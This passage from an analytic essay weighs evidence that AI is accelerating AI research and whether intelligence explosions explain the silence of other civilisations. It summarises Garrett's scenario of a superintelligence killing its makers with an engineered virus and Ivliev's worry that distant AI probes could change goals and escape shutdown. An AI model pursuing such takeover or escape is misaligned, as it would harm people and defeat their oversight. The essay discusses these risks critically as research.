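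In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, of a kind that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam, a futurist and novelist, examined the data OpenAI published with the claim. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. He estimated that their success rate fell to 80 per cent on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than the seven-month average. Extrapolating from public benchmarks would suggest that a model of that period could reach the same success rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

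The two kinds of task differ, as Naam admits, so the gap doesn't prove that the benchmarks are wrong. It also doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, since an intern can do several days' work with a supervisor's help and still get stuck when left alone. But the r condition assumes that AI does all the research, and a loop that stops every few minutes for a person is far from meeting that assumption.

Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI's report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. At that rate, a working year would come to about $150,000 per researcher. OpenAI evidently expects the agents to be worth a lot, but the spending figures don't show how much research it gets for the money.

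Staff estimates of their own productivity are the weakest evidence. Engineers whom Anthropic surveyed for the system card, or safety report, of Claude Mythos Preview said that Claude made them about four times as productive. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own randomised trial in early 2025 also gave reason to doubt such estimates, because experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

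Growth in code output can overstate how much research has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that research need not have sped up nearly as much. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it to test ideas they would once have skipped, and the rest of their work may take as long as before. As with Thorstad's bottlenecks, if coding took half of engineers' time, even instant coding would only double their useful output.

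### An outside assessment

All of these figures come from laboratories measuring themselves. The main exception, though only a partial one, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. A small team spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

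The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The team was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

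If we read this as 80 per cent of the extra speed, progress without AI help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that by 1.6. Employees using the company's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. Software research alone may have sped up by more than a factor of 1.6, because some of the progress came from growing compute, but a factor of 12 is implausible.

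The 1.9 figure depends on the method and on the unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump in 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be the tasks on which AI improves most easily.

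Outsiders can't check most of the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other laboratories how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and noted its finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

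METR also had access to a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, it called exceeding 2 plausible, and one of its indicators implied 1.97 by METR's calculation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outside measurements are valuable because a company that has promised to take precautions above a threshold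 has an incentive to conclude that it is just below it.

Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. These forecasts are mostly based on the same redacted evidence, so they add little to it.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Doubling the pace of research once is different from a loop that keeps accelerating on its own. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number is based on comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. Below 1, the effect dies away, though progress may still be rapid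 for other reasons. A laboratory could pass 1 before any acceleration becomes visible.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI research is above or below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. Their model allows for people still doing part of the work, so it needs two quantities besides r: how much a more efficient algorithm raises a model's capability, and how much a more capable model raises research effort. They estimated the first from the relation between training compute and ECI scores, which gave a gain of about 4.5 points for each doubling of software efficiency. With r = 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

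No laboratory has measured that gain directly, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. If the engineers' fourfold productivity gain is taken at face value, effort doubled twice over those 16 points, or once every 8 points, which is about 9 per cent per point and well short of 15 per cent. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would mean the loop is further from sustaining itself.

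The result is sensitive to r. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, r would be about 2.1 and the loop would need only one doubling every 9.4 points. If the engineers were also right about their own productivity, the loop would already have crossed the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

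Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues implies that it would have to be slightly less than twice as strong. Much of the difference could come from how much one trusts the engineers. Under the economists' formula, Naam's range would mean that AI had multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points, which is believable for early 2026. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises related work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each further unit of AI progress costs more than the last and that new ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find.

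Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's data from inside Anthropic now suggest that it was. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, says that AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a famous open problem in mathematics within about three years, and he expects it to make similar progress at AI research. But some ideas in AI research need a long training run to test, whereas mathematics has proofs that a machine can check in seconds.

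Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help to optimise algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could improve quickly in the narrow capabilities but hardly at all in the broad ones. The loop could also speed up progress briefly and then stall, if AI improves one part of the training process and another part becomes the limit. Software that already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most double that efficiency.

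Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doesn't know whether there will be an intelligence explosion, but he expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most respects before long even without one. For the claim that all intelligent species reach a singularity, how strongly AI speeds up AI research matters mainly because it affects how much time a species has to notice what is happening and stop.

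### Bottlenecks here and elsewhere

The r condition assumes that more AI researchers always produce more research, even with hardware held fixed, but the researchers may have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold while the number of chips available for experiments does not, most of the new researchers might have no chips to test their ideas on. Estimates of how far clever researchers can make up for scarce chips have been inconclusive. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

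Better algorithms may also need bigger computers. Some recent improvements help large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals the training compute multiplied by either the algorithm's quality or the compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising the algorithm's quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. They also suggest another explanation for the pattern: engineers found algorithms suited to huge computers because they had huge computers. In that case, a species with little hardware might have found different algorithms and could have an intelligence explosion with far fewer chips.

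Electricity, money and politics vary even more between species. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a shortage of power could slow the growth of computing, and report that local opposition in the United States got at least 20 data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Another species might have abundant energy and no such opposition. One that never had a mass market for games and telephones might have far fewer chips.

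Time is a more general constraint. Growth becomes infinite at a finite date only if the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter, and training and testing take time on any planet. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also stresses the need for ever-shorter rounds. Koichi Takahashi of the Japanese research institute RIKEN adds in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) that new hardware requires physical experiments, which run at the speed of the process under study. Takahashi argues that simulation often can't replace them, because simulating unfamiliar physics in enough detail generally takes longer than the real thing.

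The speed of light limits how large a single mind can usefully become. A signal takes about 40 milliseconds to travel the width of the Earth, and a human brain responds in about 100, so a machine the size of a planet could still react about as fast as a person. A machine spread across a planetary system would need hours to form a single thought that used all its parts. It could act locally through copies of itself, but the copies would have to make decisions without consulting each other.

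Heat sets the other universal limit. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A modern transistor uses a few thousand times as much each time it switches. Takahashi estimates that the brain does about 10^16 calculations per second on 10 watts, or 10^−15 joules per calculation, and that an ordinary digital computer would need at least roughly a thousandth of that energy per calculation. The limit falls with temperature, so a colder machine could use less energy. Reversible computers, which erase no information, could in principle avoid the limit.

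These limits would end an explosion on any planet, but an explosion could go a long way before reaching them. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. At Takahashi's minimum, that would power as many calculations as 2 million billion human brains perform, or about 240,000 brains for every person alive. Calculations are not intelligence, and nobody knows how to build such a machine, but a species with brains like ours would be very far from these limits when it built its first computers.

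## Evidence from the search for other civilisations

If machines can develop so far before reaching physical limits, a species that built them a billion years ago might now be visible from Earth. Since 1960 astronomers have looked for technosignatures, signs of technology that a telescope or spacecraft could detect, and they have confirmed none. These searches provide the only evidence from outside our own planet, but the lack of confirmed detections has many possible causes, several of them unrelated to AI.

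### Birth rates and lifetimes

Frank Drake's equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, by multiplying seven quantities. The first six are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of suitable planets in each system, and the successive fractions of those planets on which life, then intelligence, then detectable technology appears. Their product is the number of new civilisations per year. The seventh is L, the number of years for which a civilisation remains detectable. The equation therefore shortens to

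N = birth rate × L

If 0.05 new civilisations appear each year (one every 20 years) and L is 200 years, ten exist at any one time. If L is a million years, 50,000 do. Because L is an average, a few very old civilisations can account for most of it. If 999 of every 1,000 civilisations last 200 years and the other lasts a billion, L is about a million years.

The economist Robin Hanson introduced the Great Filter in a 1998 essay to explain why nobody has seen a civilisation spreading through space. A filter that acts before a species develops technology, such as one of Carter's hard steps, lowers the rate at which civilisations arise, while one that acts later shortens L or keeps civilisations from spreading.

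Bostrom has written that he hopes the search for extraterrestrial life finds nothing, because a second, independent origin of life nearby would make an early filter less likely and a later one more likely. But even an early filter wouldn't be wholly reassuring. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) argue in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that if the filter is behind us, we should give a higher probability to natural disasters that sterilise planets from time to time, such as gamma-ray bursts, and one of these could still strike Earth.

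### What the searches have ruled out

Radio has received the most attention. Breakthrough Listen, the largest current programme, reported in 2020 that it had found no artificial signal from 1,327 nearby stars at frequencies between 1.10 and 3.45 GHz. If every transmitter ran all the time, in that band and in Earth's direction, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 440 such stars have one. This limit covers transmitters comparable to humanity's most powerful radars, but an ordinary television station would have been too faint to detect.

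*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) reviews the candidates that other searches have produced. The "Wow!" signal, which a telescope in Ohio picked up in 1977, has never recurred. A signal that seemed to come from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, turned out to be interference from Earth. Most combinations of direction, frequency, strength and timing remain unexplored. In 2018 the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues compared the part already searched to a hot tub of water out of all the Earth's oceans.

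Waste heat is a better test in one respect, because a civilisation gives it off whether or not it wants to communicate. A Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light, would have to re-emit that energy as infrared radiation. On the scale proposed by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses the whole output of its galaxy.

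The G-HAT survey, published in 2015, covered about 100,000 galaxies observed by an infrared satellite. None turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty emitted enough infrared light that more than half of their starlight could have been turned into waste heat, but dust warmed by newborn stars can produce the same glow. The survey would have missed a civilisation using 1 per cent of its galaxy's starlight. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, therefore treats the survey as evidence against galaxy-wide energy use but not against small machines.

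Searches for Dyson spheres around single stars in our galaxy have produced less settled results. Corbet reports that one team listed 54 candidates in 2024 and another listed seven, and that a later paper disputed them. The deep, irregular dimming of Tabby's Star suggested a partial Dyson sphere to some astronomers, but the dimming has several possible natural explanations, and radio and optical searches there found nothing.

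Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) points out that much of the Solar System has not been searched for alien probes. AI models have already picked out debris from human missions in images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, so they might recognise other artefacts too. But the sharpest of those images show about half a metre per pixel, so a football-sized probe would not stand out.

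Astronomers can therefore say with some confidence that no galaxy in the infrared survey has a civilisation capturing nearly all its starlight, and that powerful, permanent beacons are uncommon around the nearest stars. But they could easily have missed a civilisation like ours a few hundred light years away.

### Garrett's short-lived civilisations

Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, proposed in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI is the filter. He assumes that other technological species arise in the Milky Way and that all of them develop AI and then superintelligence. He sees two main dangers. Before superintelligence arrives, rival groups may put AI in charge of weapons, and its fast decisions could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Afterwards, a superintelligence might regard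 its makers as a drain on energy and space and kill them, for instance with an engineered virus.

Garrett argues that a species living on several planets would be safer, because after a disaster on one, survivors on the others could learn from it. Isolated outposts could also test AI without endangering everybody. But AI depends mostly on computation, whereas settling space requires energy, new materials and solutions to medical problems, and may take centuries. He therefore expects AI to outpace space settlement on every planet.

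From this he concludes that L is about 100 to 200 years. He estimated this figure rather than calculating it, and it assumes the point in dispute, that an AI disaster always comes before a civilisation settles other planets. His article for The Conversation instead gives less than 100 years, counting from 1960, when humans became able to exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, his estimated date for superintelligence. That figure is based on one civilisation and an event that hasn't happened yet.

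Garrett then puts L into the Drake equation. He uses 0.1 for the product of the astronomical factors and another 0.1 for the combined probability of life, intelligence and technology, which makes N about 0.01 × L, or one to two civilisations. That fits the silence, but so would many other combinations of values. He acknowledges that biologists often prefer a far lower value for the combined probability. If it were one in ten million, civilisations could last 100 million years each and the galaxy would still contain only one on average. The silence therefore doesn't support a short L unless we already know that civilisations arise often.

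Generalising from Earth to every other planet is also weak. Garrett thinks it probable that all technological civilisations will badly misjudge the effects of AI, because the pace of change is unprecedented in the history of science. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that this "probable" reflects a human outlook. A species that reproduced slowly, disliked novelty and took 5,000 years to get from radio to good computers would have far longer to settle its neighbouring planets. A reader of the post doubts that settlement would help, since a hostile superintelligence could reach a colony before the colonists did.

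### When the machines outlive their makers

According to Centauri Dreams, the main difficulty for an AI filter is that the machines remain after killing their makers, and a machine culture that went on to explore its planetary system and then other stars ought to be visible too. Garrett himself considers machines especially well suited to space travel and able to spread through the galaxy. He treats the lack of any sign of them as further support for a filter, but that filter has to destroy the machines as well as their makers.

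Of his two dangers, a nuclear war at an early stage would probably destroy the AI too, because it would still depend on people to run the power stations, while a virus would leave the machines intact. In The Conversation, Garrett allows that a war between autonomous systems could destroy the AI along with the civilisation. That would explain the silence, but it would also mean that civilisations typically die before or during the arrival of superintelligence, which would count against the strong universality claim.

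Defenders of an AI filter can reply that superintelligences may fight each other to extinction, or that a machine built for a purpose on one planet may have no reason to spread to others. Both could well happen sometimes, but the filter requires that such outcomes almost always happen. If 0.05 civilisations arose each year, the galaxy would have produced 250 million in the last 5 billion years. If one in a million left behind machines that spread between the stars, there would have been 250 such expansions. The expected number falls below one only if fewer than one civilisation in 250 million leaves such machines.

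If civilisations are common, an explanation of the silence therefore has to hold for nearly all of them. It isn't enough that AI usually destroys itself or that most superintelligences don't expand. The requirement is much weaker if civilisations are rare. If only ten had ever arisen and each had a 5 per cent chance of starting an expansion, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that none did.

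The calculation assumes that civilisations behave independently, but a common cause could make them all behave alike. If physics gave every superintelligence an overwhelming reason to turn inwards, as in Smart's transcension hypothesis, our failure to detect 250 million civilisations would be no harder to explain than our failure to detect one. Somebody would still have to identify that reason and show that it outweighs every goal a machine might have.

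### Civilisations too fast to see

A year after the filter paper, Garrett published an explanation of the silence in which nobody has to die. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, replaces L with a detection window, the period in which a civilisation uses technology that we can detect. He assumes that its technological level K grows exponentially. Below some level its signals are too weak for us, and above a higher level it uses methods that we can't recognise. The time it spends in between is

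window = ln(K_max/K_min) / α

where α is the growth rate, equal to ln 2 divided by the doubling time. He guesses that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. A millionfold improvement is 20 doublings, so the window is simply 20 times the doubling time. Multiplying it by his birth rate of 0.01 a year gives the number of civilisations detectable at once:

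| Growth | Doubling time (years) | Window (years) | Detectable civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, pre-industrial | 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Moderate, twentieth-century | 25 | 500 | 5 |
| Rapid | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| Driven by superintelligence | 1 | 20 | 0.2 |

The choice of a millionfold matters little, because even a factor of 10^15 would stretch the window to only 50 doublings. Garrett gives the example of Earth's radio emissions, whose sources changed within about 50 years from a few powerful broadcasting antennas to billions of weak mobile devices.

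The model works best for radio, which can become obsolete. All machines give off waste heat, however advanced they are, so Garrett suggests that astronomers look for lasting, large-scale signs such as megastructures. He also notes that a civilisation could be detectable for longer because of the cost of replacing old infrastructure, a moratorium on dangerous technology, or automatic beacons that outlast their builders. A superintelligence might build better beacons than its makers did. For the model to explain the silence, nearly all fast-growing civilisations would have to abandon recognisable signals, leave no beacons and keep their energy use modest.

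Civilisations that grow slowly stay detectable for longer, so searches are biased towards finding them. Suppose 1 per cent of civilisations hold back and remain detectable for a million years, while the rest are detectable for only 20. If 0.05 civilisations arise a year, 500 restrained civilisations would be detectable at any time, but only about one of the others. If astronomers find a civilisation, it could therefore well be one that stopped short of superintelligence, even if hardly any do.

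### Would a rational machine stay at home?

Superintelligences may also remain unseen because they see no point in spreading. Ivliev reports that the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued this in May 2026. Popov suggests that as civilisations become too complex for their members to manage, they hand more decisions to AI. If the main motives for conquering the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI will abandon the effort.

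Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, agrees with Popov about prestige but not about the conclusion, arguing that what is rational depends on a civilisation's goals. One that wants to survive, preserve its knowledge or study other living worlds has reason to put copies of what it values near other stars, and it can do so without building an empire. Popov's explanation also works only if every civilisation refuses to expand. Ivliev considers that a strong assumption, since a single old civilisation with different values could seed a large region.

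To support this, he calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of collectors near Earth in nine hours. The probe would cover 100 light years in 10,000 years and cross the galaxy in 10 million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. About 10,000 suitable targets lie within 100 light years, so a 10,000-year programme of one launch a year would reach them all. If each probe built two or three more from local materials, there could be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

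Ivliev states the case for such backups as an inequality, pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that destroys a civilisation without backups, V is the value it places on surviving, and c is the cost of the probes. Since c is tiny, almost any positive p and V satisfy it. But the inequality omits the danger of the probes themselves. If sending them carries a chance q of a catastrophe, for instance because a distant copy of the AI changes its goals and becomes a rival, the condition is closer to pV > c + qV. With c near zero, the probes are then worth sending roughly when p is greater than q.

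Ivliev expects civilisations to limit replication, audit their probes and keep the power to shut them down. This is hard when an order takes a century to arrive. A cautious civilisation might reasonably decide that q is larger than p, but Popov's explanation works only if every civilisation decides this, while Ivliev's works if even one disagrees.

Ivliev imagines a quiet expansion by small machines that hibernate, use little power and avoid living worlds. Waste-heat surveys wouldn't detect it. He still doubts that it has reached us, because probes that had spread so widely should have left traces in the Solar System. He prefers the explanation that no old, stable civilisation near enough to reach us ever built a self-sustaining, AI-run industry in space. This puts the filter after AI but before such an industry, a step later than Garrett does. Ivliev also treats the absence of artefacts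 as better established than it is, since by his own account searches for them remain underdeveloped.

### A galaxy of ordinary civilisations

Robin Corbet, an astronomer at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, proposes a more mundane answer, in which the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations whose technology levels off somewhat above ours. In his account, they build no Dyson spheres and make no great leap comparable to harnessing electricity. He says that a singularity may not occur, and that if it does, it will change the virtual world far more than the physical one.

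He cites two signs that progress is already slowing: the flattening growth of the fastest supercomputers, and a study finding that papers and patents have become less disruptive. He also notes that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, which he thinks suggests that a civilisation with a stable population may never want the output of a star. These trends are weak evidence for a permanent plateau. The fall in energy use is especially weak evidence about the limits of intelligence, because computers improved enormously over the same decades. A superintelligence might need no more power than a city, so a civilisation could go through a singularity and still look ordinary from a distance.

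Corbet estimates that there are about 100,000 civilisations by taking the middle of a huge range on a logarithmic scale, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Each might send out robotic probes but would lose interest after finding perhaps 100 others much like itself, and would still fear that the probes might turn dangerous. Finding that many with probes travelling at a thousandth of the speed of light would take about 1.9 million years and cover a region about 1,800 light years in radius.

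Corbet considers this the weakest part of his argument, since every civilisation has to stop exploring. Unlike a limit set by physics, boredom wouldn't stop them all. Even if each of 100,000 civilisations independently explored only enough of the galaxy to meet 100 others, the probes of about 100 civilisations would have passed through any given region, including ours. Contact between neighbours would reduce that number, but even one visit could have left something behind.

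The idea is at least testable. Corbet cites an estimate that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect radio signals leaking from a planet like Earth at up to about 650 light years. In his model, about ten of the galaxy's 100,000 civilisations lie within that distance. If the telescope searches thoroughly and finds none, either civilisations are rarer than he thinks or they leak less radio than we do.

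### An upper limit on L

In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) try to use the lack of detected signals from other civilisations to limit how long civilisations last. They assume that the galaxy has a million Earth-like habitable planets and that each produces one technological civilisation during the 5 billion years for which it can support life. On average, a new civilisation would then appear every 5,000 years. If no more than one exists at a time on average, their average lifespan, L, can't exceed about 5,000 years.

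The result depends entirely on those inputs. Rahvar and Rouhani accept anything from 100,000 to 10 million habitable planets, which would put the limit anywhere from 50,000 years down to 500. If only one planet in a thousand produced a civilisation, the limit would rise to 5 million years. They stress that their result is a constraint, not a prediction. They describe their birth rate as optimistic, but Garrett uses the same word for a rate 50 times higher. With his rate, the same reasoning would limit L to 100 years, close to the lifetime he proposed.

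The requirement that only one civilisation exists at a time is also stricter than the evidence supports. No search has ruled out a second one in the galaxy, and Rahvar and Rouhani say that lifetimes between 5,000 and about 100,000 years are fully consistent with the silence, because civilisations could overlap without ever finding each other. They see a conflict only for longer lifetimes, partly because they think any signal broadcast in the galaxy during the last 100,000 years should be reaching us now. That is wrong, because a signal from 50,000 light years away arrives today only if it left 50,000 years ago. If a civilisation at that distance broadcast for 200 years, its signals would be detectable on Earth for only 200 years.

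Even with a firm limit on L, we wouldn't know what ends the detectable period. It ends when a civilisation dies, when its machines switch to methods we can't detect, or when it stops leaking radio waves.

### Far away, or nowhere

In a 2021 paper, Hanson and three colleagues offered an explanation in which civilisations do expand visibly. They divided civilisations into quiet ones and loud ones. Loud civilisations spread fast, change whatever they reach and prevent new civilisations from arising there. A young species can therefore arise only in a region that no loud civilisation has reached yet. The absence of aliens in our own neighbourhood is partly another observation selection effect, because if they had arrived long ago, we wouldn't be here to notice.

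This doesn't yet explain why we can't see them in the distance. That requires fast expansion. Suppose a loud civilisation starts a billion light years away and spreads at 80 per cent of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, its first light reaches us after a billion years and its frontier after 1.25 billion, so we could see it coming for only 250 million years. At 10 per cent of the speed of light, the frontier would take 10 billion years, and a species in our position would very probably see several such civilisations in the sky. A singularity followed by expansion can therefore be consistent with our seeing no one, if civilisations start far apart and expand at close to the speed of light. Ivliev points out that if they expand quietly instead, an empty-looking sky is much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding.

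The remaining possibility is that no other civilisations exist. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord made the best-known case for this in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They objected to using a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. In their toy example, nine factors each have a best guess of 0.1, so one star in a billion has a civilisation and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain 100. An empty galaxy would then be almost impossible. But suppose each factor is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.2. The average is still 100 civilisations, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21 per cent, because a few low factors can make the product very small.

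The effect is far stronger with real uncertainties, which span many powers of ten for the origin of life. After taking into account that we have detected no other civilisations, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the probability that we are alone at between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy, and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. The ranges depend on how the paper describes scientists' uncertainty, and a biologist who thought life starts easily would get lower figures. Whatever the exact numbers, we know too little about the origin of life to be surprised by an empty galaxy, so there may be no paradox that AI, or anything else, is needed to explain.

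### What silence can and cannot separate

Universal restraint would also explain at least part of the silence. Civilisations that refuse to build superintelligence might also refuse to send out autonomous machines, and Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett have proposed that some might give up growth altogether. But civilisations that restrained themselves successfully would probably last a long time, so many would exist at once. At 0.05 births a year and a million years each, the galaxy would hold 50,000, about five of them close enough that the Square Kilometre Array might detect a planet like ours. Every civilisation would also have to succeed, since a single failure could produce a superintelligence that expands.

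The five main hypotheses compare as follows:

| Hypothesis | How well it predicts silence | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity, then expansion | Badly if civilisations are common; well if they are very far apart | Expansion fast enough that few observers see it coming |
| Singularity, then collapse | Well | The machines die too, in nearly every case |
| Singularity, then quiet | Well | Nearly all superintelligences avoid detectable signals and heavy energy use |
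| Universal restraint | Well so far; less well if better telescopes find nothing | No civilisation ever fails, and their ordinary signals stay below our limits |
| Rarity | Very well | One or more very improbable steps before technology |

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. Suppose we give each of the five rows a 20 per cent chance, and suppose that silence has a probability of 1 in 100 under expansion among many civilisations and is practically certain under the other four. After hearing nothing, we should lower expansion to about 0.2 per cent and raise each of the others to about 25 per cent. Those four remain equally likely, and further silence of the same kind won't change that. Any reason to prefer one of them has to come from other evidence, such as biology for rarity or the study of AI for collapse.

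Collapse, quiet and restraint are less plausible as complete explanations of the silence, because each needs nearly all of millions of civilisations to do the same thing. This objection applies before any observations of the sky are considered. Rarity avoids it, because it leaves few civilisations or none to account for. Rarity is therefore the simplest explanation, but we can also learn least about superintelligence from it, since the few species that do arise could all reach it or all stop short.

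A detection would be far more informative. A working machine probe whose makers had died out would show that at least one civilisation's AI had outlived it. Ordinary radio leakage from a civilisation a million years older than ours would be the first evidence that a species can have computers for that long without transforming itself beyond recognition. Astronomers would then have to find out whether it had chosen to stop there or been unable to go further.

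## The record of technologies that humans have held back

Astronomers have found no civilisation that stopped short of superintelligence, so the only known cases of restraint come from human history and concern other technologies. These cases are still relevant to Vinge's claim that banning an advance merely lets someone else make it first, and to the conditional universality claim, which depends on the premise that no ban on greater minds lasts.

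### Telling restraint from lack of interest

A society that doesn't build something may simply not want it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* therefore collects only cases where someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. This test excludes selfish restraint, which also matters here, since a civilisation might reject superintelligence out of fear for itself. Either kind of restraint counts only if the technology was feasible and tempting. It also matters who held back, how long the limit lasted and whether anyone broke it.

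A treaty against a weapon may save many lives even if one country cheats, but a single breach anywhere may permanently end a civilisation's restraint on superintelligence.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law, has gathered about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt, though he says many need much more analysis. Several examples in his 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, *Paths Untaken*, have explanations other than restraint. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, apparently because nobody saw the opportunity until 1733. The English did not pursue mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a taste for touring and the masculine image of petrol cars, but poor batteries are at least as likely a reason.

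Some weapons are closer examples. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have spread radioactive dust.

### Six cases

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603, then put gunmaking under official control. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the writer Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese chose to return to the sword, partly because samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained warrior.

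Later historians doubt that they went so far. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes guns as common farm tools, which villagers used against animals that damaged their crops. Regional lords also kept gunners. Maas's description of the case as a 250-year ban is therefore too strong. Japan kept its guns but hardly improved them. It had little reason to, because there was almost no fighting after 1638. American warships arrived in 1853, and in the civil war of 1868 both sides used imported rifles.

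The shogunate had no serious rival at home and little contact with other countries, so Vinge's argument from competition hardly applied until foreign pressure ended Japan's isolation. A species under one planetary government would face no foreign powers, so Japan's experience is weaker evidence than it seems that such a species would fail to hold a technology back.

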